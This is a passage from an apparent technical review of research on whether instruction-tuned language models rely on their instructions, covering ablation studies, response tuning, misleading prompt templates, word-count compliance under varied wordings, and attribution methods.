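| Full | Cut | This trained model can do without the missing words |
| Cut | Full | A model can handle full definitions without training on them |

Kung and Peng also tried cutting definitions only at test time. They used Alpaca (LLaMA-7B tuned on the Alpaca dataset) and gave it one worked example per prompt. For comparison, they trained LLaMA-7B on full or simplified definitions.

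| Model | Definitions | Classification, exact match | Generation, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no further training | Full | 45.1 | 44.4 |
| Alpaca, no further training | Simplified | 41.7 | 34.8 |
| LLaMA, trained on these definitions | Full | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA, trained on these definitions | Simplified | 56.6 | 45.8 |

On generative tasks, removing the definitions lowered Alpaca's score by almost ten points, while LLaMA scored only three points lower when trained without them than when trained with them. LLaMA could therefore learn these tasks almost as well without definitions, but Alpaca, which had already learned to follow instructions, relied on them. Comparing only the two LLaMA results would not have revealed this reliance.

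Alpaca's small loss on classification is weaker evidence than it looks. The simplified definitions still listed the labels, and even with full definitions Alpaca scored less than three points above guessing. If it had little skill at choosing between the labels, its score had little room to fall.

The tuned LLaMA models are a better test because their scores are far above the guessing baseline. They beat guessing by about 16.5 points with full definitions and by 14 with only the labels. Most of this skill must have come from the worked example, the input, the labels themselves or what the models had learned from other tasks.

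### Which parts of a definition matter

Yin and colleagues used their hand-sorted definitions to remove one type of content at a time. Each time, they deleted every sentence of that type from the whole dataset, retrained the model and tested it on 76 held-out tasks. These prompts also had two worked examples. The table gives some of the ROUGE-L scores for two sizes of T5.

| Definition in training and testing | 770M, all tasks | 3B, all tasks | 3B, classification |
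|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 47.6 | 53.6 | 70.8 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 50.0 | 51.6 | 64.9 |
| Without secondary details | 48.0 | 52.2 | 66.7 |
| Without any label information | 43.6 | 43.9 | 55.3 |
| No definition | 43.6 | 44.3 | 55.6 |
| Labels and basic facts about the task | 46.8 | 53.2 | 73.4 |

Removing the label information lowered performance as much as removing the whole definition. It left the larger model only about two points above picking labels at random, which scores 53.4 on these classification tasks. By contrast, removing the secondary details or the input descriptions had little effect on the smaller model, which even improved without the input descriptions.

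Label information consists of the list of labels and the explanation of what each one means. Their importance depended on whether the model had been trained on the same set of labels.

| Change in score after removing | Familiar labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| The list of labels | +0.1 | −15.9 |
| The meanings of the labels | −13.2 | −6.1 |

A model that has already learned a set of labels does not need the list. But "Yes" may mean "these sentences agree" in one task and "this text is offensive" in another, and Yin and colleagues suggest that the models used the explanations to distinguish these meanings. Removing the explanations would not have lowered performance if models always gave familiar labels their usual meanings, so the result is evidence against the idea that models attend only to the answer format.

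Kung and Peng also removed the explanations of labels, with much less effect, possibly because they always kept the labels themselves. A single sentence often both names and explains a label, such as an instruction to output "Text one" if the first text is simpler, so deleting the sentence removes the label too. The last row of Yin and colleagues' main table supports this explanation. When they replaced the definition with a short form giving the labels, the category of task, its subject area and the type of reasoning, the larger model did about as well overall as with full definitions, and slightly better on classification. Models seem to need some indication of the task, but it can be very brief.

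### Deleting words after training

Yin and colleagues also shortened the definitions for models that had trained on the full ones. Their program parses a definition into a tree of phrases and works from the largest phrases down to single words. At each step it deletes a phrase and scores the model on 100 examples of the task. If the score doesn't fall, the program leaves the phrase out. The researchers then tested the shortened definition on another 100 examples.

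The three-billion-parameter model kept 41% of the text on average, and its score rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The program kept 80% of the label explanations but only a third of the input descriptions. It often deleted the instruction's main verb, such as "generate" or "classify".

If deleting the other 59% of the words raises the score, those words had been making the model's answers worse, so the model had not been ignoring them. The program uses the right answers to search for deletions that do no harm, and it searches separately for each task. Its success shows that a short definition can be enough when worked examples accompany it. A user who deleted 59% of the words without the right answers as a guide would probably get much worse results.

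### Training on responses alone

In all these experiments, training still included some form of the task, if only through examples. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the instructions and trained only on good responses. Their method, response tuning, replaces every instruction with an empty string, so the model learns the probability of a response on its own, $p(y)$, rather than its probability given an instruction, $p(y \mid x)$.

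The experiments used two models of seven billion parameters, Llama-2 and OLMo, and 1,030 examples from LIMA, a small, carefully chosen set of requests and responses. A language model then judged pairs of answers to new requests, with a correction for answer length. Two evenly matched models would each have a win rate of 50%.

| Model | Untuned, wins against instruction-tuned | Response-tuned, wins against instruction-tuned |
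|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 4.7% | 43.7% |

Hewitt writes in a blog post, also called *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, that he had expected the experiment to produce a nonsense model. He ran it as an extreme case of bad instructions, to make sure that it didn't work.

He and his colleagues propose that pretraining on ordinary text already links requests to suitable responses. They think an untuned model fails because it gives other continuations, such as a second request, an even higher probability. To test for this link, they compared the probability of the right response to an instruction with that of a good response to a different instruction. By this measure, tuning did not improve the link. Untuned Llama-2 gave the right response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5%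 and 74.3%.

A simple model shows how training without instructions could bring out such a link. Suppose that response tuning multiplies the probability of each text by a factor $r(y)$ that depends on how much the text looks like a good response, whatever the instruction:

$$p'(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, r(y)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, suppose the untuned model gives the right recipe a probability of 0.002, a cake recipe 0.0001, and everything else the remaining 0.9979. If $r$ is 10,000 for both recipes and 1 for everything else, the right recipe rises to about 0.91 and the cake recipe to only 0.05. The right recipe was twenty times as likely as the wrong one before tuning, and it still is.

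Hewitt and colleagues built a crude version of this factor from three hand-written rules that require no training and do not depend on what the user asked. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the answer, change the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, and penalise repeated tokens. With these rules, untuned Llama-2 won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned counterpart, ten times its rate without them.

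There is evidence against several simpler explanations of why response tuning works. It worked equally well on OLMo after the researchers removed most of the openings that restate the request. Just under a tenth of the LIMA responses begin this way, which could teach the link between instruction and response indirectly. Replacing the words "user" and "assistant" in the prompt format with neutral letters lowered Llama-2's win rate only to 41.8%. Llama-2 may have seen instruction data during pretraining, but response tuning also worked on OLMo, whose developers did not intentionally include any.

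The result is less relevant to precise instructions. A request for a tiramisu recipe includes its subject, and a judge will rate any sensible answer on that subject fairly well. A win rate on such requests is therefore weak evidence of whether the model would follow a word limit or keep to a list of permitted categories.

A related experiment from the same paper comes closer to showing models that partly ignore a request. The researchers tuned models on a single narrow task and gave them general requests. Llama-2 tuned only on school maths problems won 23.7% of comparisons and mostly gave ordinary answers, though it tended to end them with four hash marks and a number, as the maths solutions did. When the request closely resembled a maths problem, it adopted the whole format of its training. The merchant and item tasks of He and colleagues were also very similar, so their model may have made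 its mistakes under the conditions where trained habits are strongest. After tuning on chess games, nearly every answer was a chess game, whatever the request.

### Refusals as a test of whether the request matters

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently tested response tuning on four newer models and three datasets. With a language model as judge, response-tuned Llama-3.1-8B won about 40% of comparisons with instruction-tuned versions. Human judges, who could also declare a tie, did so in 72% to 82% of cases, and otherwise chose the instruction-tuned model roughly three times as often as the response-tuned one. The researchers read the answers and found that models trained on instruction-response pairs more often chose a format that suited the request, which may explain the preference.

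They also added refusals to the training responses. Each refusal explained the safety rule behind it, but the model never saw the dangerous request that prompted it. The resulting models refused dangerous requests almost as often as models trained on the pairs, but needed more examples to do so. These models were not much more likely to refuse harmless requests with similar wording.

This is stronger evidence than a win rate. A model that had learned only how often to refuse would refuse safe and dangerous requests equally often. The tuned model had to use the content of the requests to tell them apart, even though its tuning data contained no requests.

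### Shuffled and unrelated instructions

Yin and colleagues also trained and tested models on definitions with their words shuffled, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys most of the grammar. The larger T5 scored 48.6 with shuffled definitions, compared with 44.3 with no definition and 53.6 with the normal one. Shuffled definitions therefore gave a little under half the benefit of normal ones. The rest depended on word order, which would not matter to a model that only spotted key words.

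Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025), in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, trained models of seven or eight billion parameters to mark parts of a text, such as the names of people and places. They trained the models on one task at a time with no instruction. At test time they added the normal instruction, a shuffled copy of it, or irrelevant text. Dukić (2025) prints all three in a longer account, *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks*. The irrelevant text describes a Monty Python sketch.

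Adding an instruction at test time considerably lowered the scores of models trained without worked examples. When both training and testing included worked examples, the drop was smaller, and it shrank as the number of examples grew. Dukić and colleagues conclude that instructions are largely unnecessary for good results on these tasks when the model is trained with examples.

That conclusion is reasonable for models that do only one task, but it doesn't apply to models that need the instruction to tell many tasks apart. The researchers also forced every output to fit a fixed pattern containing the permitted labels, so the software supplied the information that Yin and colleagues found most important. Since the models had never trained with an instruction, even the correct one was unfamiliar text. Dukić still recommends including instructions in both training and testing.

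Robotics researchers have used unrelated commands in the same way, with mixed results. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that changes to the command barely affected a model called OpenVLA-OFT. Its performance held up even when the researchers replaced key words with indirect descriptions, so they doubted that it was picking out those words. They suggested that it might rely on the camera and hardly use the command. By contrast, *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that replacing the command with a random sentence lowered the success rate of each of four other robot models. Changing only a noun usually did less harm. The larger drop could be because a random sentence is uninformative or because it is unlike anything in training.

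### Evidence from larger models

Most of the results that make instructions look unimportant come from small models. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, including a definition raised the score by 1.5 points for a model with 400 million parameters, 4 points for one with 770 million and 9.4 points for one with three billion. The smallest model was BART and the other two were T5, but the gain also grew with size between the two T5 models. Secondary details didn't help the smaller T5 but added 1.5 points for the larger one.

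Larger models may need less training on instructions. An and colleagues found that response-tuned Gemma-2 models won 37.6% of comparisons at two billion parameters and 40.0% at nine billion. The difference is small, and the larger model had also trained on four times as much text. Still, we would expect such a difference if more pretraining strengthens the link between requests and responses.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested models with up to 72 billion parameters. They damaged instructions in six ways, including deleting, shuffling or replacing a quarter of the words, and separately varied the proportion of damaged instructions in training and in testing. The table shows part of their results for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

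| Training | MMLU, normal prompts | MMLU, all damaged | BIG-Bench Hard, normal prompts | BIG-Bench Hard, all damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 65.8 | 60.8 | 64.5 | 55.0 |
| Normal instructions | 65.8 | 60.7 | 63.0 | 56.5 |
| All instructions damaged | 66.0 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 56.8 |

Training on damaged instructions did no harm and may have helped slightly, while damaging them at test time lowered scores by five to ten points. Over the whole study, including the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models, Alajrami and colleagues report that training on damaged instructions sometimes improved results. With Alpaca, too, the exact wording of instructions mattered little in training but much more when the trained model answered them.

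However, the untuned model did about as well as the tuned ones. Instruction tuning barely changes scores on these benchmarks, so they are unlikely to show whether damaged instructions made the tuning worse. The damage is also mild compared with a simplified definition or an empty prompt, since three quarters of the words usually remain. A test with strict constraints, such as IFEval, would be more likely to show what the model failed to learn from the damaged instructions.

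## Changing what the instruction asks and watching the answer

A model that is missing part of its instruction has to guess the task, and a good score may only mean that the guess was easy. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the instruction complete and changing what it requires. If the new instruction requires a different answer but the model still gives the old one, the changed words did not determine its answer. The letter-case test, which swapped "User" for "user", worked this way. Researchers need only the model's answers, not its probabilities, so the method also works on closed commercial models.

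A companion test rewords the instruction without changing the request. A reader who understood both versions would answer both equally well, so a change in the model's score suggests a problem.

A model may fail to follow the changed instruction for at least three reasons. The changed words may have had no effect, or their effect may have been weaker than a habit from training. The model may also be unable to do the new task, as a small model might be if it has to write exactly 12 words.

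The first two explanations are hard to tell apart from answers alone, because new wording can make an answer much less probable while leaving it the most likely one. Researchers can check for inability more easily, by testing whether the same model succeeds when the request comes in another form.

### Wrong instructions that work as well as right ones

Webson and Pavlick (2021) ran an early and influential test of this type in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* They used natural language inference, the task in the Stanford NLI dataset, but with only two answers: the first passage implies the second, or it doesn't. They wrote more than 30 templates, which are fixed texts placed around the two passages.

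| Type of template | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying the second passage? |
| Moderately misleading | Can the second passage serve as a paraphrase of the first? |
| Extremely misleading | Is this sports news? |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | Nothing |

Most of the models then trained on 4 to 256 examples with one of these templates. GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, instead had 16 examples in its prompt. The right answer always depended on whether the first passage implied the second, whatever the template's instruction was.

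Models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Misleading templates slowed some models down but made no practical difference to GPT-3. Null templates were much worse overall.

The misleading templates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the examples reward answers about inference and penalise answers about sports. A model that did use the question would soon learn to ignore it. The irrelevant templates are stronger evidence. A clear question should help a model learn faster than a remark about bonito flakes does, but it did not.

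Without examples, the test gives a model no reason to ignore its instruction. Most of the models scored barely above chance in this setting, which shows only that they couldn't yet do the task. The exception was the T0 family, which had already been instruction-tuned. T0++, the most extensively tuned of these models, got 78% right both with a proper instruction and with one that asked whether the text was grammatically correct. All the passages are grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

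T0++ could clearly do the task, so inability doesn't explain this result. The question about grammar had little effect, probably because the two passages and the choice of "yes" or "no" were enough to suggest the usual task. But T0++ was the only model that did significantly better with instructive templates than with every other type. Its instructions therefore had some effect on average, even though particular wrong ones didn't lower its performance.

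Webson and Pavlick argue that the models can't have ignored the templates altogether, since null templates worked much worse than irrelevant ones. This shows only that the presence of some text mattered. Some null templates that put the answer slot between the two passages worked nearly as well as instructive ones after 32 examples, so part of the text's benefit may have come from separating the passages.

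The answer words mattered more than the question. With the best instructive template, the small model ALBERT scored 22.2 points lower after 32 examples when "no" stood for a valid inference and "yes" for an invalid one. T0 learned faster from an irrelevant question with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a proper question with the answers "cat" and "dog". This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that label information is the most valuable part of a task definition.

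A correct instruction can also fail because its wording is new to the model. In *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2024) had 36 graduate students in language processing write 319 instructions for tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Lite, a small selection from a large collection of varied tests. They compared these with suitable instructions from the models' training data.

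The new wording lowered average accuracy for all five models, with drops ranging from 2.2 points for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 to 5.6 points for the smaller Alpaca. The drop was not statistically significant for T0++. On MMLU, where the new instructions were similar to the old ones, accuracy barely changed for most models. The worst result was on tasks with several categories, where Alpaca's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. Larger versions of Flan-T5 were affected at least as much as smaller ones.

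These models responded to differences in wording that don't matter. They could do the tasks when the wording was familiar, so the losses don't come from inability. They also didn't ignore the wording, since ignored words could not have lowered their scores.

On seven tasks, Sun and colleagues also gave Flan-T5 an instruction from its training data that described a different task with the same form of answer. For example, when the task was to identify the language of a sentence, the instruction was to name the category that four words belong to. On average, the model did better with these wrong but familiar instructions than with correct ones in new words. We would expect this if familiar wording works as a label that prompts the model to answer in a certain way, and if the input contains most of what the model needs to know about the task.

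Training on more wordings may not be enough to fix this. When the researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5 and Alpaca on paraphrased instructions, accuracy on new wordings fell. It rose when they instead trained only a short added prefix and penalised differences between the model's predictions for the original and paraphrased instructions. On BIG-Bench Lite, this raised Alpaca's accuracy on new wordings from 42.9% to 46.6%. Training the prefix without the penalty made almost no difference.

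### Sentence structure as a cue to the task

A model could recognize a familiar instruction by many different features. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied one of them, sentence structure, in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as an adverb followed by a verb and a proper noun. By this definition, "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" share a template, and in the paper's opening example a model answers "France" to both.

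To test this under controlled conditions, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 sentences that link pairs of names or terms from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France. The models had to supply the second member of each pair. Each kind of relation, such as a place's country or a person's occupation, had its own sentence structure. The researchers deliberately used vague wording that did not state the relation.

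They then tested the models on the original wording and four altered versions. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' percentage of right answers when the template belongs to the pair's own relation. For the largest model, it also gives the percentage when the template belongs to another relation. The examples come from the template for countries.

| Version | Example | 1B, own relation | 13B, own relation | 13B, other relation |
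|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 93 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 91 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 90 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 24 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | The same claim with a different structure | 53 | 84 | 50 |

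Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, and Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. But the antonyms in this example are a poor test of that, because to "lack a detachment" is more or less to be attached, so the sentence still links the two names.

Sentence structure alone was not enough for the models, because accuracy falls to 24% or less with the random-word version, which keeps the same parts of speech. The synonym and antonym versions also keep small words like "is" and "a", most of which the random-word version replaces. The models may have recognised those words together with the structure.

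The clearest effect is the drop from 94% to 40% when a pair appears in another relation's template. One model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "province" instead of "Spain", because in training that sentence structure had gone with answers about what kind of thing something is. The model followed a habit instead of giving the expected answer, but it hardly misread the sentence, which was vague enough to allow either completion. Training had provided no clue to the relation except the sentence's form. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to identify the task from a sentence's form when nothing else states it, but not that the model would follow the form over a clear statement of the task.

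The researchers also tested finished models on tasks from a public instruction-tuning collection. One task was to label the sentiment of tweets. For each tweet, they first sorted the templates into those that led a model to the right answer ("in-domain") and those that led it to a wrong one ("cross-domain"). When they then replaced words with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on in-domain templates and 48% on cross-domain ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

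This gap is hard to interpret because the way the researchers formed the groups would produce a gap anyway. A template that worked for a tweet will usually still work after a few of its words are swapped for synonyms, and one that failed will often fail again, whatever the reason. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that those models had trained on this collection. They also found that unusual sentence forms can make a model less consistent in refusing requests.

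Some of their antonym prompts for the tweets test this more directly by asking what the attitude of the message is *not*, with the choices positive, negative and neutral. GPT-4o-mini answered one of these by saying that the attitude was positive, the original label. Across the in-domain antonym prompts, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave the original label half the time. The word "not" evidently had no effect on many of these answers. But the question is odd, and a model, like a person, might treat it as a mistake and answer the more likely question.

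### Requests that go against training

A fairer test of habit uses an unusual request that is clearly deliberate. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,012 such prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. They listed what typical instruction-tuning data rewards, such as tidy formatting, commented code and correct answers, and asked for the opposite. Other language models score the answers, and after some adjustment their scores matched human-checked ones 98% of the time.

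The preprint *Inverse IFEval* (2025) includes an example of each type. In one, the model must give ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without using separate paragraphs, numbers or bullet points. In another, it must write three sentences about traffic lights, with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third. In a third, it must get exactly five of ten easy questions right.

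OpenAI's o3 had the highest English score, 75.7%, followed by o3-mini and GPT-5. The lowest score was 30.4%, from a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that answers without first writing out its reasoning. The next table compares o3 with two versions of the largest Qwen3 model, Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which does not.

| Type of request (English) | o3 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Qwen3-235B Instruct |
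|---|---|---|---|
| Code without comments | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Unusual formatting | 68.4 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Deliberate errors in the text | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Faulty questions | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| All eight types | 75.7 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

A low score means something different in each row. Any of these models can write a paragraph without bullet points, so inability does not explain the formatting failures. It might explain failures to place exactly three typing errors in a sentence or to get exactly five questions wrong, because those tasks require counting and planning.

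The faulty questions test whether a model points out errors, not whether it obeys instructions. In one, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose their total for 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. Zhang and colleagues want the model to point this out, though nothing in the prompt asks it to. If it picks the nearest option instead, it has arguably followed the instruction too closely.

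On unusual formatting, the Thinking version of Qwen3 complied more than twice as often as the Instruct version. The two versions were trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap, but ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 also scored highest when it reasoned first. If a model follows a formatting rule after reasoning but breaks it otherwise, it registered the rule, and habit is the better explanation for the failures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan its answer and check a draft against the request.

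Scores on ordinary instructions didn't reveal this weakness. Among the models the researchers compared, the Instruct version of Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval but at least eight places lower on the researchers' own benchmark.

Inverse IFEval has no matching set of ordinary requests, so it can't show which failures come from difficulty with the underlying task. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) compared ordinary and altered requests by keeping the input fixed and changing only the instruction line. They asked for the correct option and then an incorrect one on multiple-choice questions, the sentiment and then its opposite on short texts, and the answer and then twice the answer on arithmetic problems.

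Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate. With $y$ for the original right answer, $\hat{y}^{s}$ for the model's answer to the standard instruction and $\hat{y}^{ns}$ for its answer to the changed one,

$$\mathrm{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}^{ns} = y \mid \hat{y}^{s} = y).$$

The rate covers only questions the model got right under the standard instruction. It is the share of these on which the model repeated its answer when it should have changed it. The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen3.5 with reasoning turned off and averaged the results over three phrasings of each instruction. The table covers one dataset for each task: RACE-Middle (school reading comprehension), Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) and MultiArith (arithmetic).

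| Model size | Reading: accuracy | Reading: failure rate | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: failure rate | Arithmetic: accuracy | Arithmetic: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.2 | 95.7 | 82.5 | 93.6 | 8.7 | 60.7 |
| 2B | 81.1 | 98.0 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| 4B | 90.6 | 80.7 | 89.1 | 36.8 | 48.3 | 19.9 |
| 9B | 92.8 | 25.1 | 90.4 | 49.9 | 78.3 | 5.2 |
| 27B | 95.0 | 4.2 | 92.0 | 8.6 | 97.0 | 17.7 |

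The smallest model picked the correct option on reading questions 70.2% of the time when the instruction called for it and 69.0% of the time when it didn't, so the instruction made almost no difference to its choices. The largest model changed its answer nearly every time the instruction changed.

Farajidizaji and Raina conclude that the small models know how to do the tasks but don't follow the instruction. A model can have one ability without the other, but the measure shows only that the small models can find the right answer. They may still be unable to find it and then change it in one step. On the reading questions and reviews, the researchers took the model's answer from its scores for the first token, so the model couldn't write down the right option before choosing another. Letting the small models reason first would show how many of their failures come from this limit.

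A low failure rate doesn't always mean that a model followed the changed instruction. A model that picked one of four options at random would pick the right one 25% of the time, which is about the 9B model's failure rate on reading questions. In arithmetic, any number other than the original answer counts as a success, even if it isn't double that answer. The 2B model's failure rate of 21.5% is also based on only about 11 of the 180 problems, because it could solve so few.

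Results for the middle sizes depended heavily on the phrasing. On sentences from financial news, the 9B model had an average failure rate of 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across three phrasings. These figures are possible only if the model followed one phrasing over 90% of the time and failed on another most of the time. The model was therefore able to give the opposite sentiment, but whether it did depended on how the instruction was worded.

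### The same request in different words

A larger model is much more likely to obey a plain request to do something unusual, but it is not necessarily reliable when a simple request is awkwardly worded. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested thirteen models from seven providers that June. They asked the models to answer 100 short factual questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and used a program to count the words.

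The next table shows how often the models met the target under five wordings of the same rule. The average excludes two Gemini models because their recorded answers were so short under every wording that the researchers could not rule out a fault in their data collection. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most advanced Anthropic model in the study, and GPT-5.5, which ran with its reasoning turned off, was the most advanced OpenAI model.

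| Wording, with N as the target | Average of 11 models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.2 | 80.7 | 63.7 | 53.7 |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words" | 36.9 | 67.0 | 62.3 | 36.0 |
| "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" | 34.0 | 67.7 | 57.7 | 36.3 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 27.9 | 78.3 | 42.7 | 4.0 |
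| "Use no word count except N" | 18.7 | 24.0 | 32.3 | 7.7 |

The first row, with the plainest wording, gives a rough idea of ability. The average model missed the target half the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 missed it about a fifth of the time. Counting words is hard for a model that can't revise its answer. That difficulty doesn't explain the differences between rows, since the questions and targets are the same in each. Opus 4.8 could meet most of these targets, but under the last wording it met fewer than a quarter.

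Besides missing the rule, the models gave very short answers more often under the last wording, where 9.3% of answers had at most two words, compared with 0.5% under the first. Asked for the chemical symbol of gold in five words, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct five-word sentence under the plain wording and only "Au" under the last one. It may have taken "no word count" as a request to be brief, or defaulted to the shortest natural answer.

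Some of these sentences are clumsy, so Zhan and colleagues asked five people whether each one required exactly N words. The five answered "yes" 90% of the time for the last wording and every time for "no length other than N words". That second wording still lowered average compliance by 12.2 points, so unclear instructions can't account for the whole effect.

Negative phrasing doesn't account for it either. The researchers also tried "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which is clear and positive. Across the nine models in that comparison, compliance was 36.7%, compared with 54.9% for the plain wording. Opus 4.8 fell from 80.7% to 35.7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed. The results don't explain why this wording affected Opus 4.8 so much more than the other two.

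Another rule required the models to use a given keyword exactly once. On average, six models complied 77.4% of the time when the rule was worded positively and 44.3% when the wording told them what to avoid. GPT-4o mini fell from 70.3% to 9.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose slightly, from 88.0% to 91.0%. Most of the extra failures were answers without the keyword, which suggests that some models applied the word "avoid" to the keyword itself. A model that makes this mistake uses the key words of the instruction but combines them wrongly.

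Another test required an answer in JSON, a standard data format, with no other text. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero under all three wordings. Both can surely write JSON, so the failures probably come from habit. Adding an introduction or formatting marks around the data would be enough to fail every time. The "avoid" wording had the highest average score in this test, so no single style of instruction is safest for every rule.

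These effects are large enough to change which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first among the eleven models with the plain word-count instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first. Of the pairs of models that could be ranked under both wordings, 24.1% swapped places.

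## Measurements inside the model

When a model gives the same answer after its instruction changes, the new words may have had no effect, or an effect too weak to overcome a learned tendency. Researchers who can see the model's internal calculations can investigate which explanation is right by estimating how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer, or by changing the model's internal representation of the task and checking whether the answer changes.

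### Estimating what each word contributes

Current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and update that list in a series of layers. In each layer, several attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. For each position, a head assigns the available tokens attention weights that add up to one.

Attention weights alone are a poor guide to a token's importance, because a head can give a token a large weight and still pass on nothing that affects the answer. Saliency scores therefore also use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a given quantity changes slightly. A gradient near zero means that small changes in that quantity barely affect the output (*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 review).

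He and colleagues took their saliency score from *Label Words are Anchors* (2023). For an attention weight $a$ and the loss $L$ on the answer, a score of this type is

$$I = \left|\, a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \,\right|.$$

Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.5 and the loss changes at a rate of 0.1 per unit of weight. Its score is the product, 0.05. Another token with a weight of 0.2 and a rate of 3 scores 0.6, twelve times as high despite its lower weight. A researcher can score a whole phrase by averaging over all the links from its words to the answer. *Demonstrating Mutual Reinforcement Effect through Information Flow* (2024) does this and also averages over the remaining pairs of words as a baseline.

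The gradient describes only very small changes, so the score can be badly wrong about large ones. Suppose an output rises in proportion to an attention weight, reaches its maximum of 1 at a weight of 0.2, and then stays flat. At a weight of 0.4 the gradient is zero, and so is the score, although cutting the link would lower the output from 1 to 0. A more careful method, here called attribution, raises the weight from zero to its actual value in small steps and averages the gradient along the way:

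$$\mathrm{Attr}(a) = a \int_0^1 F'(sa)\, ds,$$

where $F$ is the output as a function of the weight. In the example, the gradient is 5 for half of the way and zero for the rest, so the average is 2.5 and the attribution is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, which is the true effect.

### A check on two tasks

He et al. used saliency to test whether KPIG, their training method, made a model rely more on the key parts of an instruction. They picked two tasks at random from Super-NaturalInstructions. In one, the model decides whether two medical questions are "Similar" or "Dissimilar". In the other, a generation task, it finds words in a text that refer to the same thing.

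On the medical task, the key parts of the instruction contributed more to the answer in the last four layers of the KPIG model than in those of models trained with rival methods. The researchers measured this at the first token of the label, such as the "S" of "Similar". The effect was much weaker on the generation task. The researchers suggest that the parts of a generation prompt differ less in importance. They also attribute the weaker effect to GPT-4's trouble with generation instructions, which give it few constraints to extract. But they also describe both tasks as having significant constraints, and their annotations for the generation task require answers to be taken from the text and separated by commas.

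The positive result is a useful sanity check, but two tasks can't support much more than that. The medical instruction contains the words "Similar" and "Dissimilar", so a model that copies one of them will show a strong link from the key parts to the label whether or not it has compared the questions. Both tasks were in the training data, so the check can't show what happens with an unfamiliar instruction. KPIG's training was also designed to produce a stronger link from the key parts, just as it was designed to produce high masking scores.

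### Pseudo forgetting

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) make more use of attribution in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, a study of models that seem to forget old tasks. They argue that such a model often keeps the ability to do an old task but no longer uses it when given the original instruction, which they call pseudo forgetting.

They trained five models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on 15 classification tasks in sequence. The models learned to write an explanation before the answer. One failure closely resembles the merchant and item case. When asked whether one sentence implies another, a model answered "Health and Wellness", a topic label from the last task in its training. It had correctly answered "entailment" before it was trained on later tasks.

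The researchers first supplied the opening of a correct explanation and let the model continue. Performance rose as the opening got longer, and eventually returned to its earlier level. The table shows how much of the explanation each model needed to recover fully on two inference datasets, MNLI and RTE. The last column shows how often an opening of that length revealed the answer, according to GPT-4o.

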